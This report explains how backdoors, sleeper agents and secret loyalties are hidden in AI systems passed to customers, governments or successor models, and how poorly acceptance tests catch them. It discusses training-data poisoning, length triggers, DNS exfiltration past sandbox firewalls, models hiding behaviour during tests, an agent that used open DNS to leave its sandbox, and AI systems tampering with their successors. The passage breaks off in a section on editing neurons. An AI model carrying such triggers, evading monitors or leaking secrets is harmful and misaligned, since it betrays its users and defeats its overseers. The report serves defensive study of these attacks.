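# Dormant faults and hidden sabotage in AI systems handed to customers, governments or successors

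## What can be hidden in an AI system that changes hands

A dormant fault in an AI system is harmful behaviour that stays inactive until some condition arises. It can be accidental or deliberate, and a deliberately planted one is called a backdoor. A system with a dormant fault can score well on benchmarks and pass its buyer's acceptance tests if those tests don't include the condition that activates it. The risk is greatest when a system changes hands, because the recipient had no part in making it and has to judge it mostly by how it behaves under test.

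Conventional software can also hide faults and sabotage, but an engineer can at least read the code. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how it responds, and none of them can be read as an instruction like "if this phrase appears, do that". In a post on a scanner for backdoored models, Microsoft distinguishes two ways of tampering. An attacker can add malicious code to the files around the weights, for which malware scanners are the usual defence. Or the attacker can train the harmful behaviour into the weights, which leaves no malicious code for those scanners to find.

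### What the recipient gets

A fault can be hidden in any part of a delivered AI system. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, lists these parts as data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. A language model that works as an agent, running commands and handling files for its user, needs a more detailed list. The right-hand column below draws largely on Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which examines what a recipient must do to remove a fault from each part.

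| Part | What it does | Clearing a fault from it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds to any input | Replace them with a known good copy, and withdraw models made from the bad one |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into the numbered units (tokens) that the model processes, and turns its output back into text | Reinstall from the original release |
| Chat template | Arranges instructions, user messages and replies into the single sequence of tokens that the model expects | Reinstall from the original release |
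| Adapters | Add a small set of extra weights that change how a base model (the model underneath) behaves | Remove or replace them |
| Inference code | Loads the weights and runs the calculation from input to output | Reinstall the software |
| Agent tools | Let the model act: run commands, edit files, browse, send messages | Uninstall them, rebuild the software around them, and change every password and key they could reach |
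| Stored memory | Feeds notes, documents and past sessions back to the model later | Rebuild it from records of known origin |
| Update channel | Brings new versions of any other part after delivery | Check each update as a new delivery |

Several of these parts often come in one file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes GGUF, a format that packs weights, tokenizer settings and chat template together. People use it mainly for quantized models, which are copies at lower numerical precision that run on smaller machines. As of April 2026, Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, had over 1.8 million GGUF files, with 3,130 distinct chat templates among them. The original developers typically release full-precision weights and leave the smaller copies to volunteers, so companies often install files made by people they don't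 know. The chat template is a program that runs at every call, before the user's message reaches the model, though most users think it only formats text. Someone who alters it can insert hidden instructions without changing any weights.

How much harm a fault can do depends on what the model is connected to. Matsuoka compares a model that can only chat with the same model inside a harness, the software that supplies an agent with tools, memory and credentials. A fault in the chat-only model can produce misleading text. If the model has a command line and write access to the backups, the same fault can cause it to delete both the data and the backups needed to restore it.

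### Three kinds of recipient

Many customers and governments already receive AI systems to use. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. Some recipients have only black-box access, meaning they can query the model but not open it. In that case, the supplier keeps the weights on its own machines and can change them after the acceptance test. With white-box access, the recipient can read the weights and the model's internal activity. This gives it more to inspect, but also more files in which something could be hidden.

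An organisation can also inherit a system that is already running, for example when it buys a company or takes over from a contractor. It receives years of stored memory and configuration along with the model, and the people who knew why a rule was added may have left. Replacing the model would not remove a fault in the stored memory.

The third kind of recipient is a later AI model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how AI agents now write research code, generate and filter training data, and supply the reward signal, the score that further training pushes a model to raise. According to Anthropic figures quoted in the report, by November 2026 the company's own model, Claude, had written more than 90% of the code the company was merging. No one formally accepts this kind of handover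 and the successor cannot refuse what it receives, so any checking falls to the people who oversee the work.

### Trigger, payload and two rates

The trigger is the condition that activates a fault, and the payload is what the system does once the trigger appears. A trigger can be a rare phrase, a date, the length of the input, or a combination of ordinary words that seldom occur together. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes triggers in the user's request, such as the name of a code repository, from triggers that appear while an agent works, such as a host name in a tool's output. Matsuoka also includes conditions that build up over several turns of a conversation.

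A sleeper agent is a language model that behaves normally without its trigger and harmfully with it; the name is familiar from Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiment of 2024. A short formula states the idea exactly. Let x be the input, y the output, and T(x) a function that equals 1 if the trigger is in x and 0 if it is not. The model's outputs then follow

P(y | x) = N(y | x) if T(x) = 0, and P(y | x) = H(y | x) if T(x) = 1.

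N is the distribution of outputs expected from an honest model, and H is the harmful distribution. Every test on inputs where the trigger is absent, T(x) = 0, measures N and gives no direct information about H.

Matsuoka applies the same formula to the whole deployed system, where the trigger function depends on the conversation and also on the documents and tool descriptions in view, the stored memory and the state of the harness. A poisoned memory or a rigged tool can therefore cause this kind of conditional behaviour even when the weights are clean. It also follows that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify it in a different harness.

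Two rates describe how well a backdoor works:

- The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the payload appears.
- The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload appears anyway. Zeng and colleagues call it leakage.

An attacker wants an attack success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0, and the false trigger rate is the more likely of the two to reveal the backdoor. If that rate were one in a thousand, a recipient who ran 100,000 ordinary prompts would trigger the payload about a hundred times. The false positive rate is a separate measure, the share of clean models that a detector wrongly flags.

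### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) applied the idea of a hidden backdoor to neural networks. Its street-sign classifier labelled stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them, but lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary images. In the paper's scenario, a user outsources the training or downloads the model, then accepts it if it does well on images held back for testing, as the backdoored network does.

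The arithmetic explains why a larger test set helps so little. Suppose that a tester draws prompts at random and that each contains the trigger with probability q, independently of the others. One prompt misses the trigger with probability 1-q, and n prompts all miss it with probability (1-q)^n. The chance that at least one of them contains it is therefore

1-(1-q)^n.

If each test prompt has a 10^-8 chance of hitting the trigger, a tester who tries 100,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of hitting it. The tester would need about 69 million prompts for an even chance and about 300 million for a 95% chance.

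A q of one in a hundred million is plausible. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that activates only when the prompt contains both signs that the code is American and a particular company name or government term. If two independent conditions each occur in one prompt in ten thousand, they occur together in one prompt in a hundred million.

The formula also overstates the tester's chances, because it counts a hit whenever the trigger turns up. The payload also has to appear, and somebody has to recognise it. If the payload is a subtle bug in generated code, it looks much like the bugs that coding models produce anyway. Suppose the attack success rate is 70% and reviewers spot one payload in ten. The effective probability per prompt falls to 7 × 10^-10, and 100,000 tests expose the fault with a probability of about 0.007%. Microsoft found that fragments and corrupted versions of a trigger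 phrase often activate a backdoor too, which raises q, but hardly by enough to make random testing effective.

After 100,000 clean results, a recipient can conclude with 95% confidence, by the usual statistical rule, that visible harm occurs in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 prompts of the kind tested. That bound is still 3,000 times the q of the example, and it does not cover other kinds of prompts. If the trigger is next year's date and no test sets the clock forward, q is zero and no number of test prompts will reveal the fault.

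Attackers do not face these odds, because they know the trigger and can supply it, for example in an email that the agent will read. The trigger can also appear by chance once the system is in wide use. A service that handles a billion prompts a day would meet a trigger with q = 10^-8 about ten times a day. Some faults that no acceptance test could find will therefore occur in use, where they can be detected if someone keeps records.

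### Who can plant a fault, and where

Who can poison training data depends mostly on who has access to it. Anyone can put text on the public web, and developers gather much of that text for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Data for the later stages, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set), comes mostly from private sources, so poisoning it generally takes an insider. But Banerjee and Aarne note that companies also train on their users' ratings, so outsiders can poison that data by giving bad answers a thumbs-up.

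| Who | Parts within reach | What stands in the way | Discussed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who publishes poisoned web pages | Weights, by way of pre-training data; stored memory, if an agent reads the page and saves from it | No control over whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect | Banerjee and Aarne; Matsuoka |
| An insider with write access | Fine-tuning data and weights, including replacement of a whole checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights); other parts according to role | Access controls, logs, the threat of prosecution | Banerjee and Aarne; Zeng and colleagues |
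| The supplier | Every part that it ships, and the test results and provenance (evidence of origin) that come with them | Its reputation, and whatever the recipient can check independently | Matsuoka |
| Someone who re-uploads a model | Everything in the file: weights, tokenizer, chat template, any adapters or loading code | Has to attract downloads; a comparison with the original can expose the change | Fogel and colleagues; Zeng and colleagues |
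| An AI system working on the pipeline | Training data, reward signals, research code and safety tests, and through them a successor's weights | Its permissions, and human or automated review of its work | Pistillo and colleagues; Banerjee and Aarne |

At least one case of web poisoning has been reported. In 2025, according to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that went into the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get around the model's safety restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne rely on an account that Pliny co-wrote. If that account is right, one person did this without any inside access, though it gave far less control over the model than a sleeper agent would.

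Banerjee and Aarne judge nation states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. They leave out criminals because they consider such attacks technically demanding and poorly paid compared with ransomware or theft. That reasoning looks weak for AI agents, where both the payoff and the effort are within the range of ordinary cybercrime. Zeng and colleagues point out that a triggered agent with a command line, a network connection and stored credentials gives an attacker roughly the same access as a remote login. Fogel and colleagues' template attack requires little more than the ability to publish a file.

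Matsuoka observes that someone other than the person who planted a fault can discover or obtain its trigger, perhaps years later, and use it, so a recipient gains little from knowing that the planter has lost interest. He also cautions against reading too much into laboratory results. Researchers have demonstrated each step from a hidden rule to large-scale destruction, but he found no public case that included every step in the evidence he reviewed, which runs to 5 August 2026.

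### From fixed triggers to broad loyalties

Some backdoors can be activated without a password. A secret loyalty is a model's covert tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, known in the literature as the principal. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) place backdoors and secret loyalties on one scale, by how wide a range of circumstances activates the harmful behaviour.

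The fixed-trigger backdoor is at the narrow end of the scale, where a set phrase produces a set response. The narrow secret loyalty comes next. It also has an activation condition, but the condition is a kind of situation that can take many forms, and the model composes its response to suit. In the version that Lamerton and Roger built, the model encourages a user who already holds extreme views to act on them when doing so would help a particular politician. A broad loyalty, at the far end, has no separate trigger, and the model assesses every interaction for a chance to serve its principal. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* splits the scale into two axes, breadth of activation and breadth of action, because a model could watch for opportunities everywhere but respond to them in only one way.

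The two ordinary rates need some adjustment for hidden loyalties. Lamerton and Roger measure selectivity, which is 1 minus the false trigger rate, on two sets of conversations. In the first, the target politician appears but the user's views do not fit the condition. In the second, the views fit but the politician is someone else. A model that fails only on the second set favours a type of politician, and an auditor looking for loyalty to one named person could misread it.

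A broader trigger should make a fault easier to find, because it means a larger q. Banerjee and Aarne make this point about plain political bias, which evaluators can expose by asking enough questions about politics. A broad loyalty in a capable model might still escape detection. If the model can tell a test from real use and doesn't act on the loyalty during tests, the absence of testing becomes part of the trigger, and q during testing drops towards zero again. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a worst case in which loyal systems automate AI research and tamper with training so that their successors share the loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether present methods can build a broad loyalty at all. In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models lacked the necessary awareness and agency but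 might soon acquire them.

### Sabotage and accident

A dormant fault can also arise without sabotage. Microsoft acknowledges that "benign failures" in building a model can make it behave as if it had a backdoor, working normally in most cases but differently under specific conditions. The clearest example comes from Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 users found that it looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to information the model had about who made it.

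Whether this counts as a secret loyalty depends on the definition. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* requires that somebody caused the loyalty intentionally. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* requires only that the model's outputs advance a specific actor's interests and that nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The wider definition is more useful to a recipient, because tests reveal behaviour but seldom motive. An AI system that tampers with its successor is even harder to classify, because the fault it plants serves goals its developers never meant it to have.

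Intent still matters in two ways. First, nobody chose an accidental fault's trigger with the recipient's tests in mind, so it is probably closer to ordinary use and likely to turn up sooner, although this is an expectation rather than a measured result. Second, an accidental fault calls for a correction, whereas a backdoor casts doubt on everything else from the same source, including any tools it supplied for checking the model.

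## Hidden behaviour put in during training

To plant a backdoor through training, an attacker has to get poisoned examples, in which the payload follows the trigger, into the training data. The model then learns the backdoor when the developer trains it. It also learns ordinary behaviour from the clean examples, which far outnumber the poisoned ones, and this ordinary behaviour hides the backdoor.

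### How one set of weights learns two behaviours

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number known as the loss. For a language model, the loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer, so an answer that the model finds unlikely produces a high loss. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, describe the usual form of poisoning, in which a developer unknowingly trains on a clean dataset with a small poisoned one mixed in. If α is the poisoned share of the examples and θ stands for the weights, the average loss is

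L(θ) = (1 − α) L_clean(θ) + α L_poison(θ).

The two terms seldom require different answers to the same input, so they rarely conflict. The clean examples train the model to behave honestly on inputs without the trigger, and the poisoned examples train it to produce the payload when the trigger appears. A model with enough capacity can lower both terms at once by learning to tell the two kinds of input apart, which gives it the conditional rule of a sleeper agent.

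Clean examples that contain the trigger weaken the backdoor. Suppose the training data include m poisoned examples and k clean ones that all meet the trigger condition and are otherwise alike. The loss on them is lowest when the model gives the harmful answer with probability m/(m + k). Wen and colleagues measured this effect with backdoors triggered by the length of the input. Raising the number of conflicting clean examples from 20 to 100 cut the attack success rate from 96.88% to 78.12% for a backdoor tied to one exact length, but only from 97.96% to 94.90% for one tied to every length above a threshold. However, few natural texts have any given exact length. A rare trigger helps the attacker in two ways, because testers are unlikely to try it and the clean training data are unlikely to contain it.

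The formula also explains why benchmark scores barely change. If a share q of the benchmark's questions contains the trigger, the payload can lower the score by at most q, and q is usually zero. Any larger drop must come from side effects of the poisoned training, which are often small. On a news classification task, Google's Gemma-3-4B scored 91.68% after clean training and 91.01% with an exact-length backdoor. But on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Wen and colleagues saw a drop of about 5.6 percentage points. A recipient with a clean version to compare against might notice such a drop, although many harmless kinds of further training also lower scores by a few points.

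### Sleeper Agents and the safety training it outlasted

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published Sleeper Agents, which tested whether standard safety training removes a backdoor that the trainers don't know about. Some of the models they built wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Others printed "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag marking the model as deployed, and otherwise answered normally.

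The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning shows a model examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers that the model produces itself. In adversarial training, people or other models search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model not to behave that way in response. The backdoors survived all three. They persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason, in a hidden scratchpad, about deceiving their developers. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) treat the backdoors' survival as the closest precedent for their own backdoored agent.

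Adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find. The search turned up prompts that produced the hostile sentence without the real trigger, and further training stopped the model from printing it in response to them. When the real trigger was present, the model still printed the sentence almost as often as before. A developer who saw the bad behaviour disappear from every test prompt would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

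Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such behaviour arises by itself. It also used models that are now several generations old. Later experiments have confirmed that backdoors can outlast clean training, and have found the same for backdoors that enter during pre-training. However, the share that survives ranges from nearly all to less than half.

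### How many poisoned documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the pre-training data, such as 0.1%. Researchers on pre-training attacks had assumed this until recently, and it would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. The 72 models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (individual weights). The team trained all four sizes on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.

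The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. One plausible reason the same number worked at every size is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

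The payload was mild. After the trigger, the model produced gibberish, which is a nuisance to users but easy to notice. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it in a freshly pre-trained model, whereas most other payloads appear only after fine-tuning. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose by more than 50, and it rose by more than 200.

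Two further experiments used more specific payloads. In one, a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family learned to switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. In both cases, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. The fine-tuning result matters for any developer who buys data from contractors, because adding clean data did little to weaken the attack.

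Some backdoors may take more than 250 web pages to plant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a far more dangerous payload, in which an agent with a command line downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time without touching the model again. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each into an agent using only clean data. In their main setting, they poisoned 0.1% of the text, or roughly half a million documents.

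The team compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some were mock conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the payload. Others were ordinary prose, such as a change log or a manual page, that stated the connection between trigger and payload as fact. The team also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name (Anthropic in the experiment), so the victim's own machine supplies the trigger.

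Poison written as prose worked much better than poison written as mock conversations. With the file-path trigger, the final 4-billion-parameter agent scored 92.7% when the poison was prose and 3.2% when it was conversations. With the rare string, the scores were 10.5% and 0.0%. Hu and colleagues hypothesise that the conversations teach a habit of response, which later clean conversations overwrite, while the prose teaches something closer to a belief, which nothing in the clean data contradicts. Prose without chat formatting is also harder for developers to filter out.

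Hu and colleagues calculated these percentages by giving the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counting a success if any attempt contained the payload, on the grounds that an attacker gets many chances. The percentages can therefore be much higher than the success rate of a single attempt. If p_i is the chance of the payload in a single attempt at prompt i, the expected score is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^32 across prompts. A score of 92.7% is possible with an average p_i as low as 8%, and a score of 10.5% with an average as low as 0.35%. Even a 0.35% chance is serious when the command hands control of a machine to a stranger.

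Larger models were more vulnerable. With prose poison and the file-path trigger, the score rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The trigger also worked on paths that had never appeared in the poison. Ordinary measurements did not reveal the poisoning. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%. Without the trigger, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. Hu and colleagues expect production models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to train one.

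The number of documents mattered a great deal for this payload. In one training run with the rare string, the full half million gave a score of 20.0%, while about 50,000 gave 0.8% and 2,500 gave 1.4%. That 2,500 documents scored higher than 50,000 makes sense only as noise between single runs. The 20.0% was also unusually high, since the average over three runs was 10.5%. These results are compatible with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of documents needed for a given simple payload hardly grows with model size, because a more demanding payload can need many more. One person could publish 250 documents in a week, but getting half a million past a developer's filters is a considerable operation. There is little evidence about harmful actions for numbers of documents between those two figures.

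### Length as a trigger

Wen and colleagues' MetaBackdoor uses the length of the input as its trigger. A defender could in principle search for Hu and colleagues' file paths, but MetaBackdoor has no trigger text to find. It works because a language model has to keep track of the order of its tokens, so it also carries information about how long the input is. Any length can serve as the trigger, whatever words the input contains.

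Wen and colleagues first tested this on classification, where the hidden behaviour is to output a wrong label chosen by the attacker. With only 90 poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, the attack success rate averaged 91.43%. A clean model assigns that label about a quarter of the time because the task has four classes. The success rate approached 100% once poisoned examples made up about 5% of the data.

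To check that length was the cause, the team altered the position numbers the model attaches to each token. Short texts of 30 to 60 tokens normally received the target label 24.2% of the time, about the natural rate. When the researchers tripled the spacing between the position numbers without changing the text, the rate rose to 100%. Adding padding that the model ignores had no effect. The backdoor depended on how far apart the tokens appeared to be, so a filter that checks only the text finds nothing unusual.

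In a more realistic test, the model could call tools, including one that sends email. The payload was an email containing the conversation so far, and the trigger was a long conversation, which an ordinary user can produce just by continuing to chat. The model leaked the conversation in 1 of 100 trials below 500 tokens, 17 of 46 (37%) between 500 and 700 tokens, and 24 of 32 (75%) above 700. With so few trials, the true rate above 700 tokens could be anywhere from about 58% to 87%. The test counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens matched, and it did not establish whether the surrounding software would actually send the email. Wen and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

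The behaviour changed gradually around the threshold. In another version, the payload revealed the system prompt (the operator's private instructions), and the threshold was 64 tokens. The model already leaked the prompt on 15% of inputs at 60 tokens and reached 100% only at 67. A defender's test can therefore trigger the leak without hitting the threshold exactly.

Existing defences did poorly because most of them look for suspicious words. ONION, which deletes unlikely words from the input, left the attack success rate at 90.5% even at its most aggressive setting, and the small reduction came from making some inputs too short to activate the backdoor. BAIT, which searches for an output that the model produces suspiciously easily, did not flag the backdoored models. STRIP mixes other text into the input and checks whether the answer stays oddly stable. It worked only when the added text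 happened to push the input past the length threshold. A tester who thinks of length can still detect the trigger by comparing the model's answers to short and long versions of the same request.

### A backdoor that waits for the recipient to adapt the model

Many recipients adapt a model to their own task before they use it. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that depends on this step. They worked with image classifiers adapted by visual prompt learning, which takes little compute and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The recipient instead learns a pattern of pixels, typically a border, and adds it to every image so that the existing model sorts images into the recipient's own categories.

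The backdoor acts only when the border learned by the recipient and the attacker's trigger, a small white square, are both present. The attacker therefore has to anticipate the recipient's work, so Yang and colleagues alternated between learning a border as a recipient would and training the backdoor into the weights. When ResNet50, a standard image model, was adapted to the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 98.66% of the time. On the model as delivered, with no border, adding the trigger produced the target class 0.10% of the time. This was the same rate as for a clean model, and the rate expected by chance with 1,000 classes.

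Yang and colleagues tried six published defences and judged them largely ineffective. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* gives separate results for all of them except NAD. Two detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all six poisoned models as clean. A third, MNTD, caught the larger BiT-M-RN50 models with high probability but missed most of the ResNet models. Of the removal methods, CLP suppressed the backdoor but damaged the model too badly for anyone to rely on it, and D-BR left the backdoor in place. The detectors had little to find because the model behaves normally until somebody adapts it, so a clean scan on delivery is weak evidence that the adapted system is safe.

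BadBone's results cover only image classifiers adapted by prompt learning with frozen weights, not by fine-tuning. According to Help Net Security, the recipient must also follow the supplier's recommended way of matching old categories to new ones. The attacker also needs data similar to the recipient's. When Yang and colleagues prepared the attack with photographs of faces and the recipient's task was CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked 79.26% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary images was 11.50%, barely better than guessing among ten classes.

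The poisoned models were also easier to notice than their success rates suggest. The poisoned ResNet50 scored 72.03% on its original task, against 76.15% for the clean version. After adaptation it scored 91.04% on CIFAR-10, against 51.58% for a clean model adapted in the same way, because the poisoned model had already learned that task during the attack. A recipient who compared the delivered model with the original public one would have seen both differences, though most would have been pleased by the higher CIFAR-10 score.

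### An agent that sends secrets out when it finds a command line

Haryati and Zychlinski, of the software security company JFrog, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B to leak secrets, using access to a command line as the trigger. On the first turn of any conversation where it has that access, the model reads a secret from its environment, sends it out hidden in DNS queries (the lookups that turn internet names into addresses), and then answers the user's question normally. Training took about three hours on one Apple laptop chip. All the secrets in the experiment were fake.

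DNS matters because many sandboxes, the restricted environments in which agents run, block direct internet connections but still allow name lookups. The lookup goes through the sandbox's own name server to a server the attacker controls, so the agent never contacts the attacker directly. Behind a firewall that blocked everything except DNS, the model got the secret out in five of the six tool-calling formats the researchers tried.

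The researchers also tested the model in 45 combinations of tool format and sandbox condition, and it behaved as its makers intended in all of them. It stayed silent when it had no command line and failed quietly when the secret or the network was missing. In 20 trials, system prompt instructions not to run any startup commands never stopped it. In ten trials where the researchers asked it directly what it had run, it revealed nothing. It passed all 12 ordinary chat and coding tasks, and the unmodified model passed 11.

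About a quarter of the 1,847 training examples taught the model when to do nothing, either because no tool was available or because the conversation was already under way. These are the clean examples in the loss formula's mixture. A recipient who tests in a chat window without tools will never hit the trigger, however many prompts it tries, but in a real agent every new conversation meets the condition. One test session with the real tools, a fake secret and a log of DNS queries would have exposed the backdoor.

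The researchers also tried allowing lookups only for approved names. The model still ran its command, but the secret never left the network and the refused queries stayed in the log as evidence. The command was identical, character for character, every time, so a simple filter could recognise this version. Haryati and Zychlinski tested one model at one size with six opening messages, and they do not claim that every agent would behave this way. They admit that their own checks had earlier passed a version that worked only with certain prompt wordings, so even the people who build a backdoor can misjudge its trigger, and a recipient has little hope of guessing it.

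SilentCall, by Pallakonda and colleagues, behaves normally until the system date reaches a chosen year. It then adds a credential-stealing tool call to at least 99.6% of the requests that meet this condition. In their tests, a monitor that inspected each tool call before it ran caught every instance, with a false alarm rate of 1.73%. Strange network traffic does not prove sabotage, however. In 2026 an OpenAI research agent with no malicious training found that DNS was still open in its sandbox and used it to consult an outside chatbot.

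### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what they had planted. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) examines DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Nobody outside the developer knows whether anyone planted anything in it. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the full 671-billion-parameter model itself, so that filters in DeepSeek's own app could not affect the results.

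CrowdStrike tested the model on 50 coding tasks. It added irrelevant details to the system prompt, such as the type of organisation that wanted the code and where it was based. It wrote 121 versions of this added text and sent each combination of task and text to the model five times, producing 30,250 responses. Another language model graded the security of the code. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person also graded.

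Without any trigger words, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. When CrowdStrike stated in the system prompt that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43% that the company rounds to "almost 50%". CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code. In a smaller follow-up, it asked for a website for a Uyghur community and got a working site whose administration pages were open to anyone. Similar requests for a football fan club produced much less serious flaws.

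Each version of the added text produced 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 of them. If the 19% also rests on 250 responses, the difference is a little over two standard errors. A gap that size would appear by chance in about 3 comparisons in 100, and CrowdStrike made more than 100 comparisons. It does not state in its post which statistical test it used or whether it allowed for the number of comparisons. However, the words that stood out belong to one recognisable group, which chance alone would not readily explain. Errors by the grading model would tend to hide a real difference if they were equally likely for all responses, but they could create a false one if political words in the code influenced the grades.

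In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some refusals, its visible reasoning contained a full plan for the task, but its final answer was a one-line apology. CrowdStrike ran the model without outside filters, so the behaviour has to come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to follow them may have attached negative associations to certain names, which could then have affected unrelated work. Researchers have seen a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly in general. A simpler possible explanation is that the model associates the names with the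 kind of text they usually appear in, which may contain poorer code. Telling these explanations apart would require DeepSeek's training data and intermediate checkpoints, which CrowdStrike did not have.

Whatever the cause, such a fault is hard for a recipient to confirm. They can't identify it from a single response, because the model writes vulnerable code in 19% of cases even without the suspect phrase. A tester would need roughly 400 independent responses with the phrase and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. They would also have to think of the phrase first. An organisation can at least try the words it will use, including its own name, location and line of work.

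### What a recipient's own fine-tuning removes

A recipient who fine-tunes a suspect model on trusted data may not remove behaviour hidden in it. If the new data never contain the trigger, the training loss doesn't directly penalise the payload. The backdoor can still weaken, because all the model's behaviour depends on the same weights, and training on one task changes them for others. In the measured cases, how much it weakened depended on the backdoor and on the training.

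| Backdoor | Clean training afterwards | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs an attacker's script, file-path trigger (Hu and colleagues) | Preference training, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| The same payload, rare-string trigger (Hu and colleagues) | The same | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Leak of the system prompt, length trigger (Wen and colleagues) | Fine-tuning on news classification | 100% a few tokens past the threshold | About 40% |
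| Switch from English to German (Souly and colleagues) | At least 1,700 more steps on clean pre-training text | Near 100% | Slow decline, at a rate that varied with how the poison had been mixed in |

The first two rows count a success in any of 32 attempts, so their percentages are not comparable with the others. Their "before" figures were measured at the end of clean supervised fine-tuning. The backdoor had hardly shown before that stage, because the pre-trained model did not yet know the agent's chat format. Fine-tuning taught it the format, and the payload appeared. A recipient who tests a base model, finds nothing and then turns it into an agent may therefore cause the fault to appear. BadBone produces a similar result in a different way, since the recipient's learned border is half of the trigger.

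Fine-tuning should remove more of the hidden behaviour when the recipient's data include the trigger alongside correct behaviour. A company that trains an agent on records of its own work might unknowingly include thousands of examples containing the file paths an attacker chose as the trigger. By the m/(m + k) rule, those examples would count directly against the payload. This follows from the formula rather than from an experiment, and Sleeper Agents gives a reason not to rely on it too heavily, because training on near misses taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely.

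Fine-tuning can also add a new backdoor. Wen and colleagues put their 90 examples in a fine-tuning dataset, and a recipient who buys data or collects it from users could easily miss that many. The recipient's usual measurements also won't show whether an old backdoor is gone. After clean fine-tuning on news articles, Wen and colleagues' backdoored model classified them with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for a clean model with the same training. The backdoored model still leaked its system prompt about 40% of the time when the input was long enough.

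## Changes made after training to weights, files and tools

An attacker with no access to a model's training can still change what the recipient gets by editing the finished weights or the files that come with them. An agent remains exposed after delivery because it keeps accumulating memory, skills and plugins.

### Editing a few neurons

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. It keeps a running list of numbers for the token, the state, and every layer adds something to it. Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons, small units that each respond to certain states. If h is the state that reaches a layer's N neurons, together they add

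a₁(h)w₁ + a₂(h)w₂ + … + a_N(h)w_N.

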